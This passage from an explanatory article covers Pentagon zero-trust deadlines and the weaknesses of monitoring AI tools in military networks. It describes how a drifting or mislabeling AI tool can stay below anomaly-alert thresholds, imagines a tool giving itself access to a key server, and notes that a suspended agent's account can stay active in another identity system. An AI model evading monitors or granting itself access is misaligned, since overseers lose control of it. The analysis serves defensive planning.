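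Monitoring for unusual behaviour has a related weakness. If the tool has ranked certain vehicles too highly since its first day, the monitor will treat this as normal. A slow change may also stay below the threshold for an alert. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that build up over several sessions, so buyers have little basis for comparing how well monitors detect them.

John Kindervag, who coined the term "zero trust", told Bernstein that if a zero-trust system fails, "it’s a policy failure in some part of the process". That is a fair description if the tool can read the duty roster or give itself access to the key server. It fits the bus less well, because the policy the squadron needed was "label vehicles correctly", and the network could enforce that only if it had a reliable way to identify vehicles without the tool.

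### The Pentagon's 2027 deadline

In its 2022 zero-trust strategy, the Pentagon set a deadline of 30 September 2027, the end of the fiscal year, for its IT networks to reach a "target level". This level consists of 91 activities, and the "advanced" level brings the total to 152, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon to Release Updated Zero Trust Strategy by End of Year* (2025).

The Department of Defense's *'Zero Trust' Architecture Could Prevent Adversary Data Theft, Protect Warfighters* (2025) reports that the department's 58 components had completed 14% of the target-level activities by February 2025. They had 31 months left to complete the other 86%, so they would have to work about five times as fast as they had since 2022. This may be more feasible than it sounds, because organisations often spend the first years planning and buying. But identity management and data labels, which the policy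 engine needs to make sensible decisions, were among the areas that lagged.

Progress since then has been uneven. MeriTalk's *Military Cyber Leaders Accelerate Zero Trust, Modernization Efforts* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was on schedule in February 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Coast Guard Task Force Takes On Zero Trust at Scale* reports that the Coast Guard was behind in October and still had to move 300 applications to modern identity management.

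In December, Pentagon official Ryan McArthur said that the department and the military services still ran several separate systems for managing identities, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation*. An administrator who suspends an AI agent in one system may therefore leave its account active in another.

The Pentagon is applying zero trust to weapons last. In 2025 it issued guidance for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, but set no deadline, as Perez reported for MeriTalk. In February 2026 it still planned separate guidance for weapon systems. Officials had earlier suggested 2035 as the goal for weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD floats 2035 as goal for zero trust in weapons systems*. More recently, UA.News' *Pentagon names 2030 as target for cyber protection of weapons* cited a Defense News report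 that 2030 is the target for beginning the rollout. The two dates are compatible if the work takes about five years.

Much of the delay comes from old hardware. A Coast Guard official quoted in the same account said that certifying a gun system takes 15 years and that some changes require opening a ship's hull. Weapons also have to work when their network fails. A drone that needed a distant policy engine to approve every command could become useless if an enemy jammed the link, so it would need to store some of the rules on board.

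If these dates hold, the squadron's planning and targeting tools could come under zero trust years before its drones do. The network would check every file the targeting tool opened, while the drone would still accept any order with a valid tag.
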